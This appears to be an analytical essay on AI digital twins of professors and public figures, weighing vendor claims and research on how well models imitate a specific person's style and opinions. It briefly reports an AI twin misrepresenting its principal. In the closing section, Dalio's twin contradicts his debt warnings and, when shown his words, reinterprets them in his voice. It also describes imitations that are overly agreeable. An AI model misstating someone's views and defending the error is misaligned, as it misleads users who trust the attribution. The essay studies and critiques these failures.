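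Some twins do more than answer questions. Pria can question a student about a topic and assign a mark out of 100, which the teacher may use or ignore. Canvas Community's *DeVry's Agentic AI Professor* describes a conference session on DeVry University's version of the twins. These twins monitor what students do in Canvas, choose a way to help and contact students without waiting for a question. They also coach and grade, and a mistaken grade would harm a student more than an answer in the wrong tone.

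### Changing the language model

In August 2024, four months after launching the twins, Praxis AI changed their default language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a switch it had built for this purpose. Clarke told Anthropic that "it worked like a charm" and that the company could adopt new Claude models as soon as they came out, without taking the service offline.

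Clarke told EdScoop that he preferred Claude for its personality, its guardrails and its ability to follow instructions. The last two reasons are sensible, but the first is odd, because a professor's twin should have the professor's personality. Drew Bent of Anthropic told the same reporter that his company had "invested a lot in the character of Claude". A twin that runs on Claude probably has some of that character, which the professor had no part in designing.

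A 2026 tutoring experiment suggests how much a tutor's manner depends on the model. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 AI tutors the same two short prompts and had them teach students for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The researchers then checked the conversations for six teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain their reasoning and letting them attempt a problem before showing the solution. The tutors' scores clustered by the company that made the model, with no overlap between companies' ranges. The prompts left most decisions to the model, so a detailed description of a professor would probably narrow the gaps but not remove them.

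When Praxis AI changes the model, the twin keeps its name, instructions and documents, but everything the model contributes can change. The invented twin of Kurzweil could then reverse its pension advice in the same voice, even though Kurzweil had not changed his mind.

Changing the model can also improve a twin, since a model that follows instructions more closely may sound more like the professor. Praxis AI could test this by asking the twin the same hundred questions before and after the switch, shuffling the answers and asking the professor which ones they would have given. Clarke describes no such check. It would matter far more for a twin that people consult for one man's opinions than for questions about due dates. Such a twin will eventually have to change models, because companies withdraw their old ones.

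### The professor at Clemson

Anthropic's main example is a bioinformatics professor at Clemson who struggled to give his 125 students timely feedback. After he introduced his twin, engagement "soared" and average grades rose "significantly". Anthropic gives no numbers for either and doesn't name him.

He is almost certainly Feltus, because Feltus teaches bioinformatics at Clemson and Instructure's own case study of Pria there is about him. Clemson's web page about his research also lists him as chief scientific officer and co-founder of Praxis AI, so the professor reporting on his own course is apparently one of the company's founders. Neither Anthropic nor Instructure mentions his role at Praxis AI, and Feltus signed his endorsement on the Canvas website only as a professor.

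Feltus told Instructure that he asked his students to raise their hands if Pria was helping them, and "everybody's hand went up instantly". This is thin evidence, because few students would keep their hands down in front of a professor who had helped found the company and would be grading them. He may well be right about his students, though, and a founder's class is a natural place to try a product first.

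He estimates that about a quarter of the students he works with are terrified of being wrong and of asking him questions. They can ask Pria instead, because "There's no judgment. There's no fear." In his Canvas comment he attributes this to Pria not being human. If he is right, a twin that closely resembles their professor might frighten these students too. Instructure, however, expects students to feel a more personal connection with a digital version of their professor than with "a random robot". Both could be true of different students, but neither company reports comparing a twin with a plain assistant that has the same course material.

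The other example is a social sciences class at a university that Anthropic doesn't name. Its twin reportedly answered 2,000 questions a week, and the average grade rose from a C to a B. Clarke told EdScoop that 90% of the questions arrived outside working hours. A professor who spent one minute on each question would need 33 hours a week. The weekly total is hard to interpret without the class size. It would mean an average of 16 questions per student in a class of 125, but only four in a class of 500.

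Clarke says that students keep asking about dates, assignment requirements and other facts that are already in the course handouts, and that they use the twin because asking is easier than searching. He says this leaves professors with harder and more interesting questions in person. A large share of the 2,000 questions, then, probably needed very little of the professor's personality or judgment.

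### The published figures

Praxis AI's later figures differ from its earlier ones. In another Stevie Awards entry, Praxis AI cites the Anthropic case study for 70% engagement and a 35% improvement in performance, but Anthropic's page gives 75% for engagement and has no 35% figure. Praxis AI repeats the 70% and 35% figures in a listing on Amazon's marketplace for cloud software, where it now also sells a service to build a custom twin. Amazon notes there that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of vendors' descriptions.

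| Source | Students who used a twin | Comparison | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75%, "regularly interacting" | 14% for generic AI tools | Class averages up a full letter grade |
| EdScoop, quoting Clarke | 75%, asking about coursework | 14% for traditional chatbots | Some classes up from C to B |
| Praxis AI, awards entry | 70% | None given | 35% improvement in performance |
| Praxis AI, Amazon listing | 70% | 14% for basic chatbots | 35% improvement in learning; full letter grade |

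The change from 75% to 70% may be harmless, since an average can fall as customers join, and Praxis AI claims in the Amazon listing to have more than 500 implementations. The 35% is more puzzling because Praxis AI doesn't explain which outcome improved, or over what period. The percentage also depends on the grading scale. A class average that goes from 75 to 85 points out of 100 has risen by 13%, but on the American four-point scale, where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3, going from a C to a B is a rise of 50%.

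None of these sources defines engagement either. Anthropic's wording implies that students used the twin regularly, while under EdScoop's wording a student who asked one question in September might count. The sources also don't say where the 14% comes from. If it came from chatbots on a separate website, much of the difference could be due to the icon on every Canvas page. A fair comparison would put a generic chatbot behind the same icon in similar classes and count users of both the same way.

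Anthropic presents the grade figures as a comparison of a class before and after it had a twin. No source describes a control group. Different students took the course each time, and the professor may have changed the exam or taught better. Selection could matter too. EdScoop reports the rise for "some classes", whereas Anthropic lists it as a result of the twins in general. Grades would probably have improved a lot the next term in a few of the 60 or 70 pilots even without a twin, especially if professors tended to sign up after a bad term.

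Students could also have earned higher grades without learning more. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave about half of 153 students on a course in mathematical proof earlier access to AI help. While the others waited for access, those students scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which everybody took without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If homework counts towards the final grade, this kind of help can raise that grade without raising exam scores.

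Gains from using AI can also last after students stop using it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic for up to 35 minutes and write an essay, some with AI and some without. On a test a week later, which everyone took without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it still scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Those who had used it for explanations kept their advantage, but the few who had it write for them did not. So some of the rise from C to B might reflect real learning, though a course grade can't show how much.

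### A trial with a control group

Nobody outside Praxis AI appears to have published a study of its twins. The most useful comparison is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial of AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. It followed 7,200 students in 55 classes from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that replied with questions, simulated clients for students to interview, and guides to the course materials. None of the universities that Praxis AI names as customers took part.

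The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. They then compared each class with its own past results. If averages rose by six points in the classes with AI and by two points in the waiting classes, the researchers would credit the tools with four points, because the causes of the other two, such as better chatbots on every student's phone, would have affected both groups. They counted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI.

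Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. If the standard deviation of exam marks is 15 points, a typical value, that is a gain of four or five points. The estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals that start just above zero and reach at most 0.59, or about nine points. Praxis AI's figure of a full letter grade, usually ten points, would be roughly twice the gain in the trial and larger than the upper limit of either interval.

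Li and colleagues made some debatable choices. They left two classes out of the main analysis because the instructors had not properly introduced their tools, though the results were similar with those classes included. They also decided to exclude exams that allowed AI only after registering their plan. Most courses were in applied science and mathematics, so a social sciences class could do better or worse. Still, the trial supports the idea behind Praxis AI's product, that AI can help more when a professor adapts it to a course.

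It offers much less support for using engagement as evidence. Learning rose with no detectable change in attendance, homework completion or activity in the course software. These measures differ from the share of students who use a twin, but one instructor's comment suggests that this share can hide uneven use: "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". Among the students surveyed, 16 said the tools improved the course for every one who said the opposite. Yet scores on the universities' ordinary course evaluations didn't rise, which is a reason to be careful with a show of hands.

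A smaller study shows that a course assistant doesn't always raise exam scores. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) reports on a class of 43 that averaged 53.5% before the assistant was introduced, and 52.5% and 52.3% on the two exams after. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and the exams differed, so it can't prove that the assistant was useless. But a vendor would probably not have chosen to write about this class.

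### From coursework to opinions

Praxis AI's figures, even if accurate, do not measure whether a twin resembles its professor. *Let's Chat* (2022) describes an experiment in which a chatbot that did not use generative AI sent messages to students on large courses. It raised final grades and led more students to seek help such as tutoring. On a microeconomics course, women with the chatbot finished seven percentage points above women without it. In the GRE experiment, the AI tutors were not imitating anyone, and as a group they matched human tutors. A twin could produce large gains by reminding students of deadlines and explaining the textbook clearly, even if its professor would have explained everything differently.

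In its Amazon listing, Praxis AI says that its twins "maintain human reasoning patterns" and supports its general case for them with figures on engagement and learning. Only a test of how closely the twins match the people they are modeled on could support the claim about reasoning.

The company's work with universities is still useful experience for building RAI. Praxis AI has put one person's teaching materials into a searchable store, connected it to successive language models and answered questions from large classes. It could do much the same with Kurzweil's books and lectures. But Kurzweil Technologies' *Ray Kurzweil Unveils RAI* (2026) also promises his "reasoning, and intellectual framework", and a professor's twin can do most of its job without either. For example, it can tell a student when an essay is due without reasoning like the professor, and the student can check the date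 in Canvas.

Times Higher Education's *‘I can speak to students 24 hours a day’* (2026) reports that lecturers who have made chatbots of themselves are enthusiastic about what the chatbots can do for students, though some experiments have pointed to a need for guardrails. In *Generative Lecture* (2025), a study of AI clones that answer questions inside lecture videos, instructors liked the idea of handing over common questions but were uneasy about the clone. "It might say something I don't believe in", one said. Another did not want students to trust an answer completely just because it came with the instructor's face. Their acceptance depended on the content, and the study suggests that instructors need to check introductory material less than advanced material. Professors mostly agree about what belongs in an introductory course, but people will go to a twin of Kurzweil for his views on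 2032 and 2045, which many experts think are wrong.

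## Experiments on imitating a particular person, 2023 to 2026

An early experiment tested whether a language model could answer questions as the American philosopher Daniel Dennett would, and Dennett answered the same questions himself. Later experiments have imitated novelists, survey respondents and judges, and one used the researcher's own message history. Models have become good at imitating a person's manner but are less good at working out the person's opinions, especially unusual ones.

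### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's philosophical works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model each question four times. Readers saw all five answers to each question together and tried to pick Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

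The researchers had predicted that experts on Dennett's work would be right 80% of the time. The experts were right 51% of the time, and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. If experts recognised a share k of Dennett's answers and guessed blindly among the five options otherwise, they would score k + (1 − k)/5, so a score of 51% gives a k of about 39%. This is only a rough guide, because real experts can often rule out a bad answer or two, but it suggests that they were unsure more often than not.

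The experiment measured how often readers could spot Dennett's answer, not how often the model got his views right. Dennett argued that free will is compatible with a world governed by physical causes. A model could write a lively answer in his style, with an everyday analogy, and conclude that free will is an illusion. Some readers would pick that answer even though it contradicts one of his best-known positions. A model could also state his position exactly, but in prose so flat that nobody would mistake it for his. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that the model's answers could be far from what Dennett thought.

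The format also favors answers that sound typical of Dennett, because readers choose the one that best fits their idea of him. When his real answer is unexpected, readers pick a more predictable one, and the model gets credit for matching his reputation.

### Manner

Fine-tuning has since made stylistic imitation good and cheap. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had AI models and graduates of creative-writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked only from instructions and a few examples, trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, they estimated that a trained reader would pick the AI's passage as closer to the author's style 74%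 of the time, and a general reader 80% of the time. Authors who had written more were no easier to imitate. The median cost was $81 per author.

These models were compared with human imitators, not with the authors themselves. The prompts also specified the content in detail, so a model had to imitate Atwood's voice but not work out what she would think.

Imitation from a small sample is much less reliable. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026. Each model was given samples of Amazon reviews by 100 ordinary customers and wrote new reviews in each customer's style. Software measured the stylistic distance between the texts. On average, two real reviews were 0.20 apart if the same person wrote them and 0.37 apart if different people did, so the researchers counted an imitation as successful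 if it came within about 0.26 of the original. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors reuse their own.

The same trick could make a twin of Kurzweil look better than it is, because he repeats his predictions so often. Gupta and Ishihara also found that people with a consistent style were the easiest to imitate.

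How convincing an imitation is depends on how well the judge knows the person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five imitations of a volunteer, built on a small language model from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers who had only a short profile ranked the real answers and the imitations by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. The friends ranked the real answers first most often, but the strangers ranked one of the imitations first more often than the real answers.

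Asked whether they preferred big cities or smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities because "you get to meet all kinds of people". A fine-tuned model with no access to the old messages wrote that both had their appeal and asked the question back. A fine-tuned model with a memory of the messages answered that small cities were too slow. It got the preference right but gave a different reason, which would matter a good deal in a twin meant to think like someone. Most people who talk to a twin of a public figure know the person only from books and interviews, so they are more like the strangers than the friends.

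Wellyanto and colleagues added a human impersonator. In their game, a questioner who knows one of the researchers chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners, then guesses which one is the researcher. In 20 rounds, the researcher played against a program built on ten years of the researcher's messages, and questioners identified the researcher in 13. In another ten rounds, the program played against a friend impersonating the researcher, and questioners guessed that the program was the researcher in seven.

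Ten rounds can't show that the program is better than a friend, because ten coin tosses will give at least seven heads 17% of the time. A result of 13 out of 20 also can't show that questioners could tell the program from the researcher. The players discussed set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, which reveal more about how someone chats than about their settled opinions.

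A convincing imitation of a person can have faults that readers don't think to look for. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used models to imitate particular US Supreme Court justices questioning lawyers. People often judged the questions realistic, and they covered most of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. But the models asked too few kinds of question. The researchers also altered some transcripts so that the lawyer insulted the court or suddenly argued for the other side. A real justice would object, but the imitations were often too agreeable.

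### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied opinions directly in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. They also took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, the test and the games.

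The researchers gave a language model a participant's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person. They withheld the participant's answer to each question they were testing and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. They have since revised the study with Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models.

People don't always agree with themselves. On the 150 survey questions in the test, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. It would be unfair to expect a model to match answers that the person would not give twice, so researchers often report a normalised accuracy:

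normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later)

Simulations given both the interview and the survey matched 72.8% of answers, and 72.8 divided by 79.5 is about 92%. The next table gives the same ratio for the other simulations and for two methods that use no information about the individual.

| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
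|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everybody the same answer scores 75%, compared with 92% for the best simulation. That method falls 20.2 percentage points short of the participants' own consistency. The best simulation closes 13.5 points of this gap, about two thirds, while the interview alone closes half and demographics close about a twentieth. These fractions show how much the simulations learned about individuals better than the 92% score does.

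Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Someone who is undecided on a question and answers at random, saying yes 70% of the time, will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers yes will match 70% of that person's answers, for a normalised accuracy of 121% (0.7 / 0.58), even though it doesn't reproduce the person's indecision.

In the study's original version, the simulations used only the interviews and reached a normalised accuracy of about 85%, compared with about 70% using demographics alone. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence available on how closely a model can match a particular person, but stresses how little of a person it covers. The simulations filled in questionnaires and did tasks, but didn't have to hold a conversation, convince anyone who knew the person or keep up with the person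 over several years.

Park and colleagues also examined what information the model was using. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed most of the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Accuracy was still 67.1% when they removed a random 80% of the interview. For predicting opinions, the facts in the interview mattered much more than the wording, so a builder who concentrates on copying someone's voice is unlikely to improve those predictions much.

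In the economic games, participants decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to a stranger. None of the prompted simulations predicted these choices better than assuming that everyone would do what the average participant did. Adding surveys and two-hour interviews didn't help.

### The Columbia mega-study

A larger set of experiments at Columbia University produced much weaker results. It began with *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. On questions held back for testing, twins built from these answers matched the participants' answers 87% as often as the participants matched their own when asked again.

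Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They registered the studies in advance, and many used material that no language model could have seen. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, with all of a person's earlier answers in the prompt.

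They defined accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth and the accuracy is 83%. The twins, which were given hundreds of answers about each person, scored 74.8% on average, only 0.2 percentage points more than a model given just the person's demographics (74.6%). A model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

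They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.20, about as strong as the relationship between height and intelligence, but still better than the 0.15 for demographics alone.

Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people give similar answers to many questions. In this invented example, four people rate from 1 to 7 how much they expect AI to improve their lives, and two companies each build twins of all four.

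| | Person's answer | Company A's twin | Company B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy | | 83% | 67% |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

Company A's twins are never more than a point off, but they are useless for telling who is more hopeful. Company B's twins rank everyone perfectly, even though their answers are all two points too pessimistic. The mega-study's twins were more like Company A's. They gave plausible answers for an American adult, and these were usually not far from any particular American adult's answer.

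Peng and colleagues describe five biases behind these results. The twins' answers varied too little and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the participants they imitated. The twins relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. They expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the participants did. They were also too rational and too well informed, and tended to get factual questions right that the participants got wrong.

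If a language model is optimistic about technology whoever it imitates, this would be especially hard to detect in a twin of Kurzweil, because the model would agree with him on many questions even if it had learned nothing from his books.

The mega-study also shows why a test needs new questions. People tend to stick with the default option. The twins did not show this tendency in a newly designed experiment, but showed it strongly in a famous one, probably because the model's training data included the result.

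### Why more information helps so little

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed the mega-study and three other public datasets. They split each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because calculating it requires other people's survey answers, which the model didn't have. But a twin should capture how its person differs from the average.

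Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's deviations were stable or random, since no twin could predict random ones. They used data from *Twin-2K-500*, whose participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in the deviations was stable. A general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people accounted for 6 percentage points of that, and opinions on particular questions accounted for the other 55. For example, a person may like jazz more than most people do and dislike cilantro, and neither preference could be inferred from a general description of the person. The model captured about a tenth of these stable, question-specific opinions.

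A person's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%. By analogy, a twin of Kurzweil should do best on subjects he has covered in print. Making the twin cheerful about everything would capture his general tendency, which was much the smaller part among the survey participants.

Peng and colleagues also tried two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on participants' answers, and both captured less of the question-specific opinions than before the fine-tuning. One of them produced answers that varied almost as widely as real people's, but it attributed the unusual answers to the wrong people.

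*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different material. The researchers gave models people's writing and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire for each writer. In many of the tests, the predictions stayed close to typical scores. The average error could still be low because most people score near the middle.

Park and colleagues got considerably better results. When they checked for the mega-study's first bias, their simulations from demographics showed it, as Peng and colleagues had found. These simulations agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time but with the person only 61% of the time. Simulations from the interview and survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. They were also much more accurate than guessing the most common answer.

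The choice of questions probably matters most, though Claude Opus 5.5 and the interviews may also have helped. The General Social Survey covers attitudes that are correlated, so someone's views on religion and family are a good guide to their views on abortion. Many of the mega-study's questions were about things the original questionnaire hadn't covered. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference within one dataset, where the model captured about a quarter of people's stable opinions on government policies but less than 1% of those on other questions. The subject alone can't explain the pattern, because the twins in the mega-study did worse than average on political questions.

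### From writings to judgments

Kurzweil has written many books, so experiments that start from a person's writings are closer to his case than experiments on survey respondents. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), two models inferred people's broad political leanings from their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. The inferences became much more accurate when the researchers combined the results for many posts by the same person. But knowing that someone is conservative isn't enough to predict most of their opinions.

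In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict decisions by US Supreme Court justices. A justice's opinions explain the justice's reasoning, and later cases raise questions that those opinions did not answer. For each of 11 justices, a model scored the justice's past opinions on 14 aspects of legal philosophy, such as whether law depends on morality, and the researchers averaged the scores into a profile. A model then received the profile, the facts of another case and a yes-or-no legal question, and predicted the justice's answer. The researchers withheld the justice's name so the model could not rely on the justice's reputation.

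The test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers. A model with no profile gives the same answer for both sides, so it is right half the time. With the profiles, ten current models were right 61.7% of the time on average, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 71.2%. So a summary of how someone reasons helps predict what they will decide, even if it includes no name or quotations.

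The average combines very different results for majority opinions and dissents. Without profiles, the models sided with the majority about 91% of the time, possibly because their training text included news of the rulings. Profiles made them more likely to side with dissenting justices, but they still got only 41% of the dissents right, which is worse than chance, compared with 83% of the majority opinions. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash got only 53% of the dissents right.

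Kurzweil disagrees with most experts on many of the questions people would ask him. A language model is trained on his forecasts but also on a great deal of text by people who think he is wrong, and a twin has to give his view even when most of that text contradicts it. The twin would have far more to work with than 14 numbers, because it would have his name and could retrieve what he has written about 2032 or 2045. On a new question, though, it might well lean towards what most experts think and present that as his opinion.

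### A fair test of a public thinker's twin

These experiments suggest how an outside group could test the claim that RAI preserves how Kurzweil thinks. The group would start by writing perhaps 200 questions that he has not answered in his books, lectures or interviews. Each question should require a choice and a reason. For example, if a treatment added ten healthy years but only a tenth of the population could have it this decade, should a government hold a lottery or let people buy it? Critics of Kurzweil should write some of the questions, because his admirers may think only of questions he would enjoy. A few should contain a false premise, such as that he has abandoned his date of 2045, to test whether the twin accepts it.

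The builder hands over a fixed version of the twin before seeing any of the questions. Kurzweil then writes his own answers, alone, and gives them to someone independent before anyone puts the questions to the twin. If he saw the twin's answers first, a fluent one in his own style might persuade him that it is what he would have said. The independent person can publish a hash of his answers, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. Some weeks later, Kurzweil answers the questions again without looking at his earlier answers, which shows how consistent he is.

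The main comparison should be with the twin's underlying language model, given only an ordinary search of the same books and a one-sentence instruction to answer as Ray Kurzweil. If the twin does no better, the builder's other additions have not made it more faithful to his views. The group should also test the model without the books, since its training already covered a lot about someone so famous. Finally, it should record the answer most AI experts would give, which serves the same purpose as the most common answer in the survey experiments.

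Before scoring, an editor rewrites all the answers in neutral prose and shuffles them, so that no answer gets credit for using a catchphrase. Judges who know Kurzweil's work compare each answer with his sealed one. They score the position and the reason separately, because a twin can reach his conclusion by an argument he rejects. If the builder submits several versions of the twin, the group should publish the results for all of them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results for all six of its models, rather than for one chosen after the results were known.

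Suppose that Kurzweil repeats his own position on 180 of the 200 questions and the twin matches it on 144 of those, for a normalised accuracy of 80%. If the plain model with the same books matches 140 (78%) and the usual expert answer matches 120 (67%), then most of the twin's accuracy would come from components that a competent programmer could assemble in an afternoon.

A lead of four questions could easily be luck. The comparison depends only on the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the twin alone is right on 40 of 200 questions and the plain model alone is right on 20, the twin leads by ten percentage points, and two equally good systems would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. With 100 questions and a split of 20 to 10, the lead is still ten points, but luck would produce a split that uneven about 10% of the time.

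At five minutes a question, Kurzweil would need nearly 17 hours to answer all 200, and the same amount of time for the second round. That is a lot to ask of a 78-year-old, but only he can supply the answers.

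## Twins of other public figures, 2024 to 2026

By July 2026, when Kurzweil Technologies announced RAI, people were already using digital twins of the wellness author Deepak Chopra, the investor Ray Dalio and the pastor Justin Lester to ask about meditation, money and God. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had a twin that appeared mainly in videos. All four men wanted their twins, so these cases don't raise the legal problems of unauthorised copies. Nobody appears to have tested the twins under controlled conditions, but reporters have questioned two of them at some length. Dalio's twin contradicted him on government debt, which he has repeatedly warned about.

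### Reid Hoffman's twin

In April 2024 Reid Hoffman released a 14-minute video in which he and his twin, Reid AI, interview each other. Hoffman (2024), in *Reid Hoffman meets his AI twin*, said he wanted to see how it might challenge him. The company Hour One supplied the twin's moving image, ElevenLabs supplied its voice, and a custom chatbot built on GPT-4 composed its answers. According to Hoffman's podcast Possible, the chatbot was "trained on" decades of his books, speeches and podcasts. Custom chatbots normally work from instructions and uploaded files, so it probably retrieved passages from this material rather than being fine-tuned on it.

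Hoffman asked the twin to explain *Blitzscaling*, his 336-page book on growing companies very fast, to a five-year-old. It compared blitzscaling to building the biggest tower before anyone else does, even if things get messy. He also asked for versions for Klingons and *Seinfeld* fans. Popular Science's *Watch a tech billionaire talk to his AI-generated clone* found that the summaries sounded like ordinary ChatGPT output, and mocked the stiff gestures, including one that looked like nose-picking. The ridicule is a bit unfair to an experiment, but the point about the summaries is a good one, because GPT-4 could have summarised a well-known business book without any of Hoffman's files. The video was also heavily edited, so viewers can't tell how many bad answers he left out.

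An advantage of editing is that Hoffman could reject a wrong answer before anyone heard it. Possible describes the video as "fully endorsed" by him. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the twin was still not open for general conversation. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, has since published a speaker's profile of the twin, *Reid AI*. The profile names a different supplier, HeyGen, for the visuals and calls the twin "carefully monitored", but doesn't explain who monitors it or how.

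Hoffman has a second replica, "Reid-ish", that copies only his voice. Masters of Scale's *Meet “Reid-ish”* explains that a human performer reads a script aloud and software from the Ukrainian company Respeecher converts the recording into Hoffman's voice. The converted recording keeps the performer's delivery, and a British producer who tried it thought the result sounded like Hoffman as a London gangster. People still write, research and vet the scripts.

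Hoffman defends this by comparing it to speechwriting. When he gives a speech, he doesn't announce that Susan wrote one sentence and Bob another, and listeners can still "yell at me if I've done something wrong". The comparison seems right for a script that he or his team has read, but it is much less convincing for a live conversation, where the user is the first person to see the twin's answer.

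### Digital Deepak

Twin Protocol (2024) built Deepak Chopra's twin, Digital Deepak, and unveiled it with him in Cannes in June 2024. The twin was open to the public from the start, and visitors could at first ask about a subset of his books, including a preview of one he had not yet published. By September, the material covered his video library and more than 90 books, according to Mikhail (2024) in *Wellness leader Deepak Chopra launched an AI digital twin*. The twin worked in English, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, and gave its answers in text and in audio of Chopra's voice.

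Chopra told Mikhail that the twin "doesn't hallucinate because it doesn't go to other search engines". Like Praxis AI's "hallucination-free" claim for Pria, this leaves out the fact that the language model can add things that aren't in the passages it receives. Chopra also encouraged people to ask about almost anything, from astrobiology to sex. The further a question is from his books, the more of the answer the model has to supply itself, unless the twin refuses to answer.

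Mikhail quotes the twin's harmless advice to a beginner, which is to find a quiet place, breathe naturally and focus on the area of the heart for five to ten minutes. But Chopra also wanted people to use the twin as a "health coach", and a twin that reproduced exactly what an alternative-medicine author believes about chronic disease could still give a sick person bad advice. Neither Twin Protocol nor Mikhail describes Chopra, a doctor or anyone else checking the twin's answers.

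Twin Protocol mentions no price for asking questions, but one of its two partners, Dectec, was building a digital wallet for purchases within the same "ecosystem". If the twin recommends something the partners sell, a user would have good reason to wonder whether the advice came from Chopra's books.

### Digital Ray

Dalio founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and has spent about 35 years writing down his principles for making decisions. They are unusually good material for a twin because they include rules for handling new situations as well as opinions on old ones. Fortune dates his work on the twin to 2022, and Entrepreneur's *76-Year-Old Billionaire Ray Dalio Wants People to Ask Him Questions* dates it to 2024. Dalio's announcement, reproduced in Markets Media's *Ray Dalio Launches “Digital Ray”* (2025), introduced spoken conversation to a twin that had been tested in text form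 for some months. The twin could also remember things about users who gave permission.

Dalio said that people who had tested Digital Ray found it about 95% as good as speaking with him about life and work, and about 80% as good on markets, the economy and politics. He didn't say how many people had tested it or what scale they had used. Testers who have never met Dalio can judge whether a conversation was useful but, like the strangers in the experiment with private messages, can't reliably judge whether he would have said the same things. The 95% could therefore be an accurate average of users' ratings and still be very weak evidence that Digital Ray answers as Dalio would.

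A reporter for Fortune (2025) tried Dalio's twin, Digital Ray, for an hour in November. Dalio has repeatedly warned that rising interest payments could give the US government an "economic heart attack", but the twin insisted that politicians would avert a crisis. When the reporter quoted Dalio directly, it replied in the first person that it had only emphasised the importance of dealing with high borrowing, and that a crisis was "certainly not inevitable".

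This is more serious than a wrong date. Debt is one of Dalio's main subjects and his warnings were easy to find, yet the twin reinterpreted them instead of correcting its answer. A user who didn't know the quotations would have been reassured and would have thought the reassurance came from Dalio. The reporter doesn't establish the cause. The underlying model may have leaned towards a more conventional view, as models did with dissenting judges, or instructions to sound measured may have softened Dalio's opinion into a different one.

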